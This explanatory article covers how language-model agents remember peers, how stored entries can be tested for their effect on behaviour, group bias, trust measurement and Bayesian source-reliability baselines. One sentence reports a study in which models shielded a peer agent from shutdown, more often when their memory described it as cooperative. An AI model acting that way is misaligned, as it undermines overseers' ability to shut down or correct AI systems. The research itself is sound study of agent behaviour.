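# How language-model agents' memories of other agents, including distrust, shape their later behaviour

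## How a language-model agent remembers other agents

A language-model agent is a program that calls a large language model in a loop and gives it a goal, tools and usually some memory, so that the model's output leads to actions as well as answers. Many of these agents bargain with other agents (their peers), play games against them, divide work with them or ask them for answers. After dealing with a peer, an agent may record what happened, such as that the peer broke a deal, gave a good answer or passed on something false, and that record may change how the agent treats the peer next time.

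A language model's output depends on the model's weights, which stay fixed after training, and on its context window, which is the text available to the model when it produces its next output. Nothing from one call carries into the next unless the surrounding program puts it there. Suppose a peer cheats an agent on Monday and the two meet again on Thursday. The cheating can affect the second meeting only if the program saved something about it in a memory store, meaning text or numbers held outside the context window, and then brought that item back into the window through a selection step, usually called retrieval.

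Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, a survey of the field, put this into symbols. At time t the agent's action is

aₜ = π(oₜ, mₜ, Q)

Here Q is the task, oₜ is what the agent observes at time t (which can include recent messages), and mₜ is what retrieval fetched from the store. The policy π is the model, which turns these inputs into an action. Between actions, two other operations change the store: formation turns raw events into candidate memories, and evolution merges these with older memories, resolves conflicts and discards some. Retrieval can return nothing, in which case the agent acts as if it had never met the peer. Two agents with identical stores may therefore treat the same peer quite differently if retrieval fetches different items for each. Hu and colleagues also count as memory anything a system writes into the model's weights or keeps in its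 internal states, but memory made of separate, readable items is the most common kind and has the largest literature.

### The design of Generative Agents

An early design shows every step of this process in the open. Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, built a small simulated town called Smallville, put twenty-five characters in it and let them live there for two days of game time. ChatGPT, in its gpt-3.5-turbo version, produced everything the characters did and said. (Phrases such as "Klaus chose Maria" are shorthand for model output, as the paper itself notes.)

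The characters knew each other from the start. The program split each character's one-paragraph description at the semicolons and stored the pieces as separate first memories. Some of these memories were opinions. For example, the pharmacist John Lin began with a memory that he thought his neighbour Sam Moore was kind and nice.

From then on, the program fed each agent observations, which were short sentences about what the people and objects within its visual range were doing. Every observation went into the memory stream, a running list in plain English, with the times it was created and last retrieved. Two days of observations made the list too long for the context window, and Park and colleagues add that the full list can distract the model. So at each decision, the program scored every memory and gave the model the top-ranked ones that fitted.

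The score has three parts. Recency starts at 1 and shrinks by a factor of 0.995 for every game hour since the agent last retrieved the memory. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model gives when the memory is created, in answer to a question about how poignant the event is; tidying a room got a 2, asking a crush out on a date an 8. For relevance, the program converts the memory and the current situation into vectors, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and measures how closely they point the same way (their cosine similarity). It then rescales each part so that the lowest value in the store becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, and adds them up:

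score = α₁ × recency + α₂ × importance + α₃ × relevance

Park and colleagues set all three weights, the αs, to 1.

An invented example shows how this scoring treats an old wrong. For simplicity, it omits the rescaling and scores all three parts directly from 0 to 1. A peer broke a deal three days ago, and the agent has not retrieved the memory since, so its recency is 0.995^72, or about 0.70. Its importance is 0.9, and its relevance is 0.8 because the same peer has just proposed a new deal. The total is about 2.40. The peer also said hello an hour ago, and that memory scores 0.995 for recency, 0.2 for importance and 0.5 for relevance, a total of 1.695. The broken deal therefore enters the context window ahead of the greeting and can affect the agent's choice today. Even if the broken deal's recency fell to zero, its score would be 1.70, still slightly above the greeting's.

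The rescaling in the real system gives recency more influence than that, because it stretches the gap between the stalest and the freshest memory to the full range, however short the gap is. If the store's recency values ran from 0.70 to 1, its importance ratings from 0.1 to 1 and its relevance values from 0 to 1, the memory of the old wrong would still rank first, but only narrowly, with a score of roughly 1.69 against 1.59.

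Two details of the design matter more for grudges than the exact weights. First, recency depends on when a memory was last retrieved, not when the event happened, so if every meeting with the peer brings up the broken deal, the memory keeps scoring as recent. Second, the agent rates a memory's importance when it writes the memory. If the betrayal turns out to have been a misunderstanding, the original memory keeps its high rating, and the correction is a separate memory that has to compete with it. The scoring formula allows both effects, but Park and colleagues did not test a betrayal, and nobody observed either effect in Smallville.

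Raw observations are a poor basis for judging people, so the design has a second kind of memory called a reflection, a conclusion that the agent writes from several memories and stores as a new one. Whenever the importance ratings of recent events added up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the program gave the model the agent's 100 latest records and asked for the three most salient questions that those records could answer. One question was about the relationship between the students Klaus Mueller and Maria Lopez. The program then used each question as a query to retrieve memories, and the model wrote insights from the results, citing the records behind each one by number. The program stored the insights with pointers to those records.

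Reflections could change whom an agent preferred. The agent Klaus was asked which acquaintance he would spend an hour with. Without reflections, he chose Wolfgang, a dorm neighbour he met often but only in passing. With reflections, he chose Maria, who shared his interest in research. Reflections can also draw on earlier reflections, so a mistaken conclusion about a peer can become evidence for later ones.

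The model drafted each agent's day in five to eight chunks, broke these into steps of 5 to 15 minutes, and put the plan into the memory stream with everything else. When an agent noticed somebody, the program ran two retrieval queries, one about the agent's relationship with that person and one about what the person was doing. It condensed the answers into a short summary and asked the model whether the agent should react. If the reaction was a conversation, the same kind of summary shaped what the agent said. Feng, Feng and Qin (2023), in *The Role of Summarization in Generative Agents*, interpret the whole architecture, including this step, as a chain of summarisation tasks. When John sees his son Eddy in the garden, for example, the prompt used to decide whether he speaks contains a few sentences that the model wrote from some of John's memories of Eddy, rather than the memories themselves.

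### What the characters remembered about each other

To find out which parts of the architecture mattered, Park and colleagues interviewed the agents at the end of the two days and switched parts off during the interviews. One hundred people each watched a replay of one agent's life and ranked five sets of answers by how believable they were. Four sets came from versions of the agent, and crowdworkers playing the same character wrote the fifth. The ratings, on a scale derived from the rankings, were:

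| Condition | Believability rating |
|---|---|
| Full architecture | 29.89 |
| No reflection | 26.88 |
| No reflection or planning | 25.64 |
| Human crowdworkers | 22.95 |
| No memory of any kind | 21.21 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one between the last two rows. This is indirect evidence about how memories of other agents shape behaviour, because the judges rated believability, not accuracy, and every version drew on a history that the full architecture had produced. The experiment shows that access to memories changes what an agent says, but it did not test how two days without reflection would have affected the way the agents treated one another.

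Without access to her observations, the animator Abigail Chen denied knowing Rajiv Patel, whom she had met. With access, she called him an incredible person and mentioned his enthusiasm for poetry and art. Without reflections, Maria had no idea what Wolfgang might like for his birthday, despite many conversations with him. With them, she suggested something to do with mathematical music composition. Over the two days, the share of possible pairs of agents who knew of each other rose from 0.167 to 0.74. Of 453 answers about whether an agent knew another, six had no basis in the memory stream.

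The agents also voiced opinions of each other, some of them unflattering. In a sample conversation, Tom Moreno told Isabella Rodriguez, who ran the café, that he did not like Sam Moore, who was by then running for mayor, and thought he was out of touch with the community. But in another exchange Tom praised Sam's hard work in the community, and John told a user posing as a reporter that he, Tom and a third friend had all agreed to vote for Sam. Park and colleagues do not trace Tom's dislike to any event. The agents can produce views of their neighbours, but it is unclear how far those views are based on what the neighbours did, and they do not look very stable.

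Agents sometimes failed to retrieve what they had heard, which would matter a good deal if the memory were a warning instead of gossip. Rajiv had heard about Sam's candidacy but, when asked, said that he had not been following the election closely. Tom retrieved only part of a memory, so he knew that he was to discuss the election with Isabella at her Valentine's Day party but was unsure whether there was a party. Agents also embellished their memories. Isabella correctly reported that Sam was running but added that he would make an announcement the next day, which nobody had told her. Yuriko Yamamoto described her neighbour Adam Smith as the author of *The Wealth of Nations*. Errors like Yuriko's are a particular risk for memories of other agents, because a name alone can bring in things that the model learned about somebody else in training.

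Agents did not always act even on memories they could retrieve. Isabella's party invitation reached twelve agents, and five came. Of the other seven, three said they had conflicting commitments, and four said they were interested but had made no plan to go.

Park and colleagues found the characters in Smallville too cooperative, which makes it a poor place to look for grudges. They suspected the cause was instruction tuning, which trains a chat model to follow requests politely. Isabella rarely turned down anyone's idea for her party, even when it didn't suit her, and over time she adopted other people's interests as her own. The model tended to be agreeable whatever was in the memory stream. Park and colleagues also warned that someone could talk an agent into remembering an event that never happened, but they did not test this.

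### Later designs and what each one loses

Systems built since then mostly store memories of peers in five ways: a full transcript, a sliding window, a reflection at the end of each task, a notes file that the agent edits, and a numerical record for each peer. Each method loses different information between the event and the later decision.

With a full transcript, the program records everything and shows all of it to the model, but nothing marks out a broken promise among hundreds of routine lines. According to Hu and colleagues, long raw histories also take more computation to process and can make the model reason worse. In repeated games, where experimenters can vary how many past rounds an agent sees, the length of the history is itself a factor in how the agent behaves.

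A sliding window keeps the latest messages or rounds and discards the rest. With a window of ten rounds, a betrayal or a favour in round one has no direct influence from round twelve onwards. Some systems, such as MemGPT, push the oldest messages out when the window overflows but can fetch them back later, as *Structured Distillation for Personalized Agent Memory* (2026) describes. Others replace the older part with a summary. *MemGym* (2026), a test environment for agent memory, includes a strategy in which a model condenses the older context into a record of actions, findings and decisions. The summarising prompt in *Agentic Memory* (2026) includes a warning that the summary will replace the conversation, so it must not omit anything essential. But what is essential depends on a decision the agent has yet to face, and a peer's small evasions can look unimportant when they happen. *Grounding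 Memory Summarization in Utility Intent* (2026) argues more generally that designers tune their summarisers for qualities a human reader would want, such as faithfulness and coverage, and pay less attention to how a later retrieval step will use the result.

With end-of-task reflection, the agent finishes a job or a game, writes down what it learned, and starts the next one with those notes in its context. The notes may keep a conclusion without the events behind it, so an agent that reads "Do not rely on B" may not be able to tell whether B lied five times or replied late once. Hu and colleagues warn that exceptions also tend to disappear when a system merges many experiences into one general statement. Nineteen honest rounds and one betrayal might become "B usually cooperates", which is accurate but omits the betrayal. Errors made at this stage tend to last because most systems extract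 memories only once, before anyone knows what they will be used for. *Beyond Static Summarization* (2026) makes this point about summary-based memory in general.

It therefore matters a lot whether the original record is kept alongside the conclusion. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) notes that, of the memory designs it rates, MemoryBank replaces the raw events with summaries of blocks of time, while Self-Controlled Memory keeps both the text and a summary of each item. *Structured Distillation for Personalized Agent Memory* uses the short version only as an index, so that a search returns the original conversation. The pointers in Generative Agents served a similar purpose. With a link of this kind, an agent can check a harsh verdict on a peer against what the peer did, though it may not do so.

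An editable notes file lets an agent manage its own memory, and long-running groups of agents often use one. *Agentic Memory* gives the agent operations to add, update, delete and retrieve entries. Updating an entry can erase the earlier version. If an agent's notes call B quick and accurate, and the agent changes the entry to "B is unreliable" after B has one bad day, the file no longer shows that B was ever good or when the entry changed. Hu and colleagues describe early systems that overwrote facts in this way and lost the history. They contrast these with Zep, a system that marks an outdated fact as no longer valid but keeps it. An update can also be wrong and erase a sound warning. Automatic checks can't catch every error. In *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (2026), the agent arranges its memories into topic documents, and the program verifies that references to evidence are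 valid and that the structure is consistent. The program cannot guarantee that the content is correct or complete, so a note about a peer can pass these checks and still be false.

A numerical record is the most compressed form of memory. The agent might keep a count of kept and broken deals, or an estimate of how often a peer's answers are right, and consult it when choosing whom to ask. Such a record takes little computation to update and contains no wording that a model could embellish. However, it omits the reasons, the circumstances and, in a simple count, the order of events. A peer with eight correct answers out of ten may make occasional mistakes, may always be right about arithmetic but usually wrong about law, or may have answered the first eight correctly and then stopped working properly. These differences matter when an agent is deciding whether to trust the peer's next answer.

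An agent that has to search its memory can fail to retrieve what it stored. Some systems search only once, at the start of a task, so they don't look up a peer who appears halfway through. Others let the model decide when to search. Hu and colleagues point out that the model can then fail silently by overestimating its knowledge, skipping the search, and inventing the missing information. A common forgetting rule adds to the risk by deleting the entries that have gone unused the longest. These can include entries that are rarely needed but very important, such as a warning about a peer the agent meets once a year.

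## What counts as a stored belief about another agent

It is useful to define a stored belief about another agent as a memory entry whose replacement, with everything else unchanged, would change what the agent holding it does. An agent may store dozens of entries about a peer, many of which never affect its behaviour. If its notes contain "B is unreliable" but it relies on B as much as before, it is misleading to say that the agent distrusts B.

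### The swap test

To apply this definition, an experimenter keeps the model, the task and the current messages fixed, swaps the stored item for a different one, and compares the agent's actions. In the notation of the previous section, the memory m becomes m′ while the observation o and the task Q stay the same. A model usually samples its output, so the same input can lead to different actions on different runs. The comparison is therefore between frequencies:

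effect = P(action | o, m, Q) − P(action | o, m′, Q)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent must accept or refuse an offer from B. It accepts in 80 of 100 runs when its memory contains the entry "B kept the last three deals", and in 35 of 100 when the entry is "B broke the last three deals". The difference is 45 percentage points, with a standard error of about 6, so chance is unlikely to explain it. One run with each entry would have provided almost no evidence about the effect.

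A difference of this kind could still come from something other than the entry's meaning, such as its length, its tone, or the mere presence of a warning. A careful test controls for this by checking that rewording the entry without changing its meaning leaves the action roughly the same, and that replacing the entry with meaningless text removes the effect.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, ran swaps of this sort on memories of past tasks, using four agent designs, 13 models and nine environments. Some memories were raw transcripts of earlier attempts, and others were lessons condensed from such attempts. Emptying the transcripts, or replacing them with transcripts of unrelated tasks, lowered performance substantially on most tasks. Corrupting the lessons, or replacing them with irrelevant ones, usually changed very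 little. In one design that stored only lessons, deleting them reduced the success rate, but replacing them with strings of symbols barely reduced it. The agents seem to have benefited from having a block of advice in the prompt, largely regardless of its content.

A reflection such as "B is unreliable" is also a condensed lesson, so it could fail the swap test even though the agent wrote it. But Zhao and colleagues' result may not apply to reflections like this. They attribute the failures partly to the vagueness of the lessons, and a judgement about a named agent is more specific than most advice about how to browse a website. They also measured behaviour by success rates, which can miss changes in action that don't affect success.

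*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) reports the closest experiment on beliefs about an opponent. The game was repeated hide-and-seek, in which both players choose one of two actions at the same time. The seeker wins if the choices match, and the hider wins if they differ. The opponents were programs that predicted the other player's next choice, so the researchers knew each prediction exactly. When GPT-5.4 worked from its own estimate of the prediction, it picked the best action in 66.7% of 54 decisions. When the researchers replaced that estimate with the correct value and changed nothing else, the figure rose to 96.3%.

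Xie and colleagues also supplied shuffled beliefs, which had the right format but the wrong content. The correct beliefs improved the expected payoff by about 0.30 per decision over the shuffled ones, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1, so GPT-5.4 was using the content. A model won't necessarily do this. In a separate test of a model trained by reinforcement learning, swapping true beliefs for shuffled ones changed 10.3% of final actions, but the true beliefs did not clearly improve the model's forecasts. The GPT-5.4 result is based on only six recorded matches of one very simple game, and the researchers put the beliefs directly into the prompt, so it did not test retrieval.

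Swapping an entry in the memory store tests the whole chain, including whether retrieval finds the entry, while swapping it in the context window tests only whether the model uses the entry once it is there. If only the context-window swap has an effect, the problem lies in retrieval.

If swapping an entry doesn't change a single decision, that is also weak evidence that the entry has no effect. When B's offer is so good that the agent would accept it from anybody, the warning about B makes no difference to that choice, but it might affect the next one. Experimenters need to test several decisions, including close ones, before they conclude that an agent ignores what it has stored.

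### The objection that a model has no beliefs

The swap test requires a stable effect on action, meaning one that survives repeated runs and rewording. "The agent distrusts B" is therefore shorthand for a claim that an experiment can refute, and it doesn't imply that the agent feels wronged by B or holds an inner conviction about B. Many people would object to the word "belief" on the grounds that a language model produces text, and that a sentence in a notes file is no more a belief than a sentence in an unread diary. The test can be applied without settling whether models have minds.

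Researchers use "belief" in several limited senses. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026), a study of the hidden-role game Werewolf, defines a belief as an agent's judgement about hidden information, such as which players are allies, opponents or deceivers. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) use the game-theory definition, a probability distribution over something the player cannot see, such as an opponent's strategy. They add that this need not be a belief in the philosophical sense.

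Sobotka and colleagues compared three forms a belief about an opponent might take, using Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. They decoded internal beliefs from the network's activity with linear probes, which are simple statistical models, and obtained stated beliefs by asking the model. They then wrote the decoded beliefs into the prompt to see how play changed. Pushing the internal activity towards a particular belief moved play in the expected direction in around 70% of trials of a repeated game, compared with 50% by chance. The models' actions were more sensitive to beliefs written into the prompt, although these did not reliably earn them higher payoffs. A memory store works by putting text into the prompt, which was the stronger influence on play in these experiments.

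A correlation between belief and action is weaker evidence than a swap. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) reports that in repeated games, a model's final move correlated with the type of opponent its reasoning had settled on. The belief may have driven the move, but the same past rounds could also have produced both independently.

The definition is deliberately broad, and a reader could also fairly object that it includes too much. "B writes only in French" counts as a stored belief if it makes the agent reply in French, though nobody would call it distrust. The definition identifies only which entries affect behaviour. Whether an entry is favourable, hostile or neither has to be judged from its content.

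### Five forms

An agent can record the same event in memory in different forms. Suppose B promised the agent the March sales figures by noon but sent February's at three o'clock.

| Form | Example entry | What the entry leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Record of acts | "B promised March figures by noon; sent February's at 3 pm." | How to treat B now |
| Score | "B: 0.4" | What B did, and in which kind of task |
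| Trait label | "B is unreliable." | The evidence, and whether B is late or inaccurate |
| Group category | "B is one of the sales agents." | Anything B itself has done |
| Rule for action | "Ignore messages from B." | The reason, and when to stop |

When an agent stores a record of B's acts, most of the interpretation happens when it makes a decision, so two models can read the same record and treat B differently. Some scores are more informative than others. *SAGE* (2026), a method for game-playing agents, keeps weighted guesses about which typical pattern of play an opponent follows. It keeps one set for the whole history and another for recent play, so a change in the opponent's behaviour that a single number would hide can show up as a difference between the two sets.

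Unlike most stored beliefs about other agents, a group category can apply to a peer the agent has never met. Even an accurate category may be a bad reason to trust or distrust a particular member.

Rules have the most direct effect on action and are the hardest to correct. An agent that obeys "Ignore messages from B" stops seeing evidence that might show B has improved. The rule also doesn't show why it was written. B may have lied, or B may send automated status reports that nobody needs. The rule passes the swap test in either case, because deleting it would change what the agent reads, but it records distrust only if B lied.

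### Four grounds for discounting a peer

An agent may have reason to rely less on a peer because the peer makes errors, has a conflict of interest, is deceitful or bears ill will. Deceit here means trying to make the agent accept something false. Ill will means acting to make the agent worse off even when the peer gains nothing by it. Like "belief", the term describes conduct, so it covers a peer whose operator has instructed it to obstruct the agent, whatever the peer's internal state.

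These grounds for distrust call for different responses. An honest peer makes mistakes without intending to mislead, so checking with a source that has different weaknesses will catch many of them. A conflict of interest gives the agent reason to doubt claims that the peer would benefit from the agent accepting, but much less reason to doubt the rest. If a competitor admits something against its own interest, that deserves extra weight.

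Deceit is harder to deal with than error because a deceiver chooses which statements to falsify. It may be accurate nine times so that it is believed the tenth time, so a good record is weaker evidence of reliability than it would be for a peer that only makes mistakes. Ill will mainly concerns what the peer does. An openly hostile peer may never lie, and its statements may be usable, but the agent should not trust it with a shared file.

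Suppose an agent is bidding for a contract against a rival that has never lied, and the rival mentions that the client has moved the deadline forward. If the agent has stored only the label "competitor", it might dismiss the message and miss the deadline. The label gives the agent a good reason not to reveal its own bid, and a reason to check the message with the client, since the rival has an interest in the outcome. But it omits the rival's clean record, which is a reason to take the message seriously.

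The reverse case is a friend that shares the agent's goals and keeps its promises but gets one figure in three wrong. The agent can safely tell it about the plan but should check its figures before using them. A label such as "trusted ally" can lead the agent to skip that check. A third case is an ally that lies to outsiders on the agent's behalf. It is willing to deceive, but may not deceive the agent. A memory that records only "dishonest" or only "loyal" will mislead the agent, because it leaves out either the ally's loyalty or its willingness to deceive.

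The swap test can show whether an agent acts on these distinctions. The experimenter keeps B's record fixed, changes the label "competitor" to "often mistaken", and has the agent decide whether to accept a figure from B and whether to show B a confidential plan. An agent that responds sensibly to the reason for distrust should become more cautious about the figure and less cautious about the plan. If it treats both labels as just bad news about B, neither choice will change much.

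### Changing only what the agent believes about its counterpart

Some experiments leave out the counterpart's behaviour and vary only what an agent believes the counterpart to be. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) adapts a classic social psychology task in which people divide points between members of arbitrary groups. Its 64 agents all ran on gpt-4o-mini and played pupils at the same school. In the first setting, the researchers split the agents at random into two equal groups. In the second, they put all 64 in one group and told them that the other group consisted entirely of humans.

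On each trial an agent chose one of 13 columns in a table, and each column set the points that two recipients would get. Low columns favoured the first recipient over the second, and the middle column, number 7, favoured neither. The agent never gave points to itself and knew only which group each recipient belonged to. When the recipients came from different groups, the member of the agent's own group always came first, so a low number meant favouritism towards that group. Pairs from a single group served as a baseline. The researchers used three kinds of table, in which a gain for one recipient meant a loss for the other of about twice as much, the same amount or about half as much.

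The average columns chosen were:

| Setting and cost to the other recipient | One from each group | Both from own group | Both from other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other group are agents, double cost | 4.67 | 6.78 | 6.72 |
| Other group are agents, equal cost | 4.17 | 6.84 | 6.88 |
| Other group are agents, half cost | 2.84 | 6.78 | 6.47 |
| Other group said to be human, double cost | 6.73 | 6.70 | 6.86 |
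| Other group said to be human, equal cost | 6.72 | 6.91 | 6.91 |
| Other group said to be human, half cost | 6.95 | 7.05 | 6.94 |

Among agents, a meaningless group label produced clear favouritism, which was strongest where it took least from the other group. In the equal-cost table, column 4 gives 15 points to the recipient from the agent's own group and 9 to the other, instead of 12 each. When the agents believed the other group was human, the favouritism disappeared, with no statistically significant differences from the baseline. Reversing the rows of the equal-cost table reversed the preferred columns, so the agents were not just choosing low column numbers. In the all-agent setting, the favouritism grew as the trials went on. Wang and colleagues think the agents' stored reflections reinforced it.

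Wang and colleagues explain the human result by a norm of treating people fairly that the model picked up in training. This is plausible, but the choices alone do not establish it. The favouritism among agents may also have been partly self-interested. The prompt reminded each agent that its own final outcome depended on what others gave it, so an agent might have favoured its own group in the hope that the group would return the favour. The study used one small model in an artificial task, and they say that it is not yet established whether the bias carries over to real deployments.

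Lee (2026), in *Human-Like In-Group Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Model Agents*, studied the effect of group labels over longer interactions. Lee ran 360 simulations, each with 20 agents and 500 turns, across six models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. In each simulation, half the agents belonged to a group called Kappa and half to a group called Tilon, both meaningless names. On each turn the program paired an agent with a random peer, and the agent chose to compliment, cooperate, offer an alliance, stay neutral, gossip or criticise. The agent could see a trust score for every peer, which started at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The program updated the scores by fixed rules after each action.

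All six models favoured their own group when the prompt showed which group each peer belonged to, and none did when the prompt hid this. With groups shown, agents' average trust at the end was between 0.014 (OLMo) and 0.100 (Qwen3) higher for their own group than for the other. Agents typically complimented or cooperated with their own group somewhat more often and gave the other group more neutral replies, but criticism and gossip did not increase. Limiting how often an agent could cooperate or offer an alliance did not increase the bias. When group labels appeared only twice per turn, once for the agent's own group and once for the current peer's, between 34% and 80% of the effect remained, depending on the model.

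One pair of turns from Lee's logs comes close to a swap test on a single decision. A Qwen3 agent from Kappa met a Tilon agent and then, on the next turn, a Kappa agent. Its trust score for each was 0.50, but it greeted the Tilon agent neutrally and complimented the Kappa agent. The peers' identification numbers also differed, and two sampled outputs could differ by chance, so the pair is only an illustration, and the evidence comes from the comparison across hundreds of runs.

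Lee's design also shows how one stored form can turn into another. The update rules raise an agent's trust in a peer when the agent itself compliments or cooperates with that peer, so a preference based on the group label becomes a higher score for members of the agent's own group. Later prompts then present this score as if it summarised how those peers had behaved. The size of the final trust gap depends heavily on these rules, as Lee points out, so the difference in actions is a better guide to what the models do. The models were small by current standards, and larger ones may behave differently.

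The labels in both studies contained no information about how a peer had behaved. A favourable record of a peer's conduct can also affect how models treat it. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* found that models shielded a peer from shutdown more often when their stored record described it as cooperative. An outside replication found an effect in the same direction.

### Stated trust and shown trust

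Lee's data give a reason for caution about simply asking an agent whom it trusts, though this would be much easier than running swap tests. In a repeat of the experiment that logged a one-sentence private reason for each action, the reasons mentioned a group name in only 6.9% to 30.5% of cases when the labels were visible, so most would have given a reader no hint that groups mattered.

Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, directly compared stated and shown trust in GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Two copies of the same model talked to each other, and the researchers tried to make one trust the other through friendly small talk, prewritten friendly conversations, or a system prompt describing an existing relationship such as a long collaboration, sometimes combined with small talk. There were 24 variants in all. The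 agents had no memory beyond the conversation, so the earlier messages and the system prompt took the place of a memory store.

The researchers then measured trust in three ways. They gave the model an 18-item questionnaire that psychologists use with couples, covering dependability, faith and predictability. They gave it investment games in which it could send money to the other agent for a possible return, with budgets from $10 to $100,000. They also had the other agent argue against the model's usual answer to a contentious question, and checked whether the model changed its answer. For any given model and question, the argument was identical in every variant and only the surrounding relationship changed, so this part is similar to a swap test.

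Small talk about unrelated topics made the models easier to persuade. It raised the rate at which they changed their answers to 434 yes-or-no questions by about 16 to 18 percentage points, averaged over the three models. The measures diverged most clearly for DeepSeek. Its questionnaire answers barely moved under any of the methods, yet small talk made it especially easy to persuade, and attempts to build trust reduced the amount it invested when the stakes were higher.

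Buyl and colleagues also calculated rank correlations across the 24 variants to see whether methods that raised one measure of trust tended to raise the others. A correlation of 1 means that two measures ranked the methods identically, and −1 means that they ranked them in opposite order. The two persuasion tests were closely correlated (0.88), and the three parts of the questionnaire were moderately correlated (0.34 to 0.64). Correlations between the questionnaire and persuasion ranged from −0.34 to 0.13. Those between the questionnaire and investment ranged from −0.54 to −0.04, so methods that increased stated trust tended, if anything, to go with smaller investments.

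These figures don't establish that persuasion measures trust better than the questionnaire does. A model that gives way in an argument after a friendly chat may just be more agreeable, without treating the other agent as a better source. Investment and persuasion were also slightly negatively correlated, so the trust a model shows in its behaviour is not a single quantity. With only 24 variants, many of the individual correlations are uncertain. The results still support the narrower conclusion that a model's answers to general questions about trust are a poor guide to whether it will risk money on a peer or accept that peer's claims.

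The mismatch probably has several causes. Answering a question about trust is a different task from making a decision, and the model may draw on different parts of its context to do it. Chat models also tend to be agreeable, and in the questionnaire the model had to tell the other agent whether it found that agent dependable, which encourages a polite yes. Buyl and colleagues suspect that this kind of flattery explains much of the stated trust. Models can also fail to report information they have. In four of the five comparisons by Sobotka and colleagues, the probes recovered hidden facts about the game, such as an opponent's strategy or secret card, more accurately than the model stated them when asked.

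An agent's answer still helps the experimenter decide what to test. If the agent says it avoids B because B once sent bad figures, the experimenter can look for that entry in the agent's memory, replace it, and see whether the agent starts using B's figures again.

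## How much a bad record should lower trust

The swap test shows whether a stored entry changes what an agent does, but not whether the change is the right size. Permanently dropping a peer after one wrong answer looks like a grudge, and believing a known liar looks careless, but we can't call either a mistake without a baseline for how much a bad record should lower trust. Probability theory, game theory and research on learning offer several baselines that predate language-model agents. These can differ because they rest on different assumptions about the peer.

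### Weighing a single report

When a peer asserts something, the agent should ask how likely the peer would be to assert it if it were true, and how likely if it were false. Bayes' rule combines the two with what the agent believed beforehand:

odds after = odds before × P(assertion | true) / P(assertion | false)

Odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. If the agent starts at even odds, four kinds of peer move its belief as follows:

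| Peer | Asserts the claim when true | Asserts the claim when false | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable source | 90% | 10% | 0.9 |
| Competitor | 90% | 60% | 0.6 |
| Random source | 50% | 50% | 0.5 |
| Consistent liar | 10% | 90% | 0.1 |

An agent might label both the random source and the liar "unreliable", but it should treat them differently. It should ignore the random source and ask somebody else. The liar is as informative as the reliable source, provided the agent believes the opposite of what the liar says. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) describes such a source as still having a lawful relationship with the truth.

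In practice, reversing a liar's claims is risky. It works best for yes-or-no questions, since a liar who says the meeting is on Tuesday reveals only that it is on some other day. It fails if the liar notices and starts telling the truth, or if the agent has misjudged an honest peer. Merdes and colleagues point out that if systematic liars are rare, an agent may hold more accurate beliefs by leaving them out of its model.

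The competitor's 60% applies to claims that serve its interests. If it would admit to a fault in its own product 30% of the time when there is one and 3% of the time when there isn't, an admission raises the agent's belief in the fault from 0.5 to 0.91. If the agent treats ten repeats of one self-serving claim as ten independent reports, its belief in the claim rises to 0.98, although it learned almost nothing after the first.

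All this assumes that the agent knows the peer's error rates. *Knowledge through social networks* describes two ways to proceed when the peer is a stranger and the agent does not know them. The agent can assume that the stranger is moderately reliable, for example right 66% of the time, on the grounds that communication would be pointless if people were not right more often than wrong. Or it can judge the stranger by how plausible its claims are.

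Merdes and colleagues compare two models of the second approach. In one, by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, a source is either perfectly reliable or answers at random. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 10% chance that a shared database is corrupt and a 70% chance that B is reliable. If B reports corruption, which a random source would do half the time, the agent should raise its belief in corruption to 39% and lower its trust in B to 32%. If it then checks the database and finds that B was right, its trust should rise to 82%, above the initial 70%, but it can't make that correction if it stored only its verdict on B.

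If the check shows that B was wrong, trust falls to zero, because a reliable source in this model never errs. That is far too strict for most real peers. The other model, by the philosopher Erik Olsson, allows every degree of reliability from always right to always wrong, but it can lead an agent to distrust a source that nobody has caught in an error. An agent that starts out treating all degrees as equally likely, and hears a stranger make one claim that it considers 10% likely, should lower the stranger's expected reliability from 0.5 to 0.37. It would then count the stranger's next statement as mild evidence that the statement is false.

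People, too, seem to treat some unreliable sources as more likely to be wrong than right. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) had participants rate how convincing a claim was, from 0 to 10, before and after learning who made it. Reliable sources, such as a nurse giving advice on coughs, raised the ratings by an average of 1.84 points in one experiment and 2.23 in a replication. Unreliable sources, such as a drug addict giving the same advice, lowered them by 0.72 and 1.73. Nothing in the description suggested that the addict tended to state the reverse of the truth, so under Bovens and Hartmann's model the ratings should not have changed. Collins and colleagues conclude that people are willing to treat a source as negatively correlated with the truth. It is also possible that participants first imagined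 an ordinary speaker, and lowered their ratings when they learned that the actual source was less reliable.

How far a bad record should lower an agent's trust depends on how much trust it started with, as well as on its rule for updating. Henderson and Gebharter show in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation* that Bayesian agents can move further apart on the same evidence merely because they began with different views of their sources. Two agents that disagree sharply about a peer's warning may therefore both be updating correctly, and an experimenter who wants to call one of them paranoid has to say what it should have believed at the start.

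### Keeping a running score

An agent that has dealt with a peer before can estimate the error rate from its record. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a simple method for online markets. After r good outcomes and s bad ones, the peer's expected reliability is

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

This is the mean of a beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each level of reliability is, given the record. A stranger starts at 0.5. One bad outcome lowers the figure to 0.33, while seven good outcomes and one bad give 0.8.

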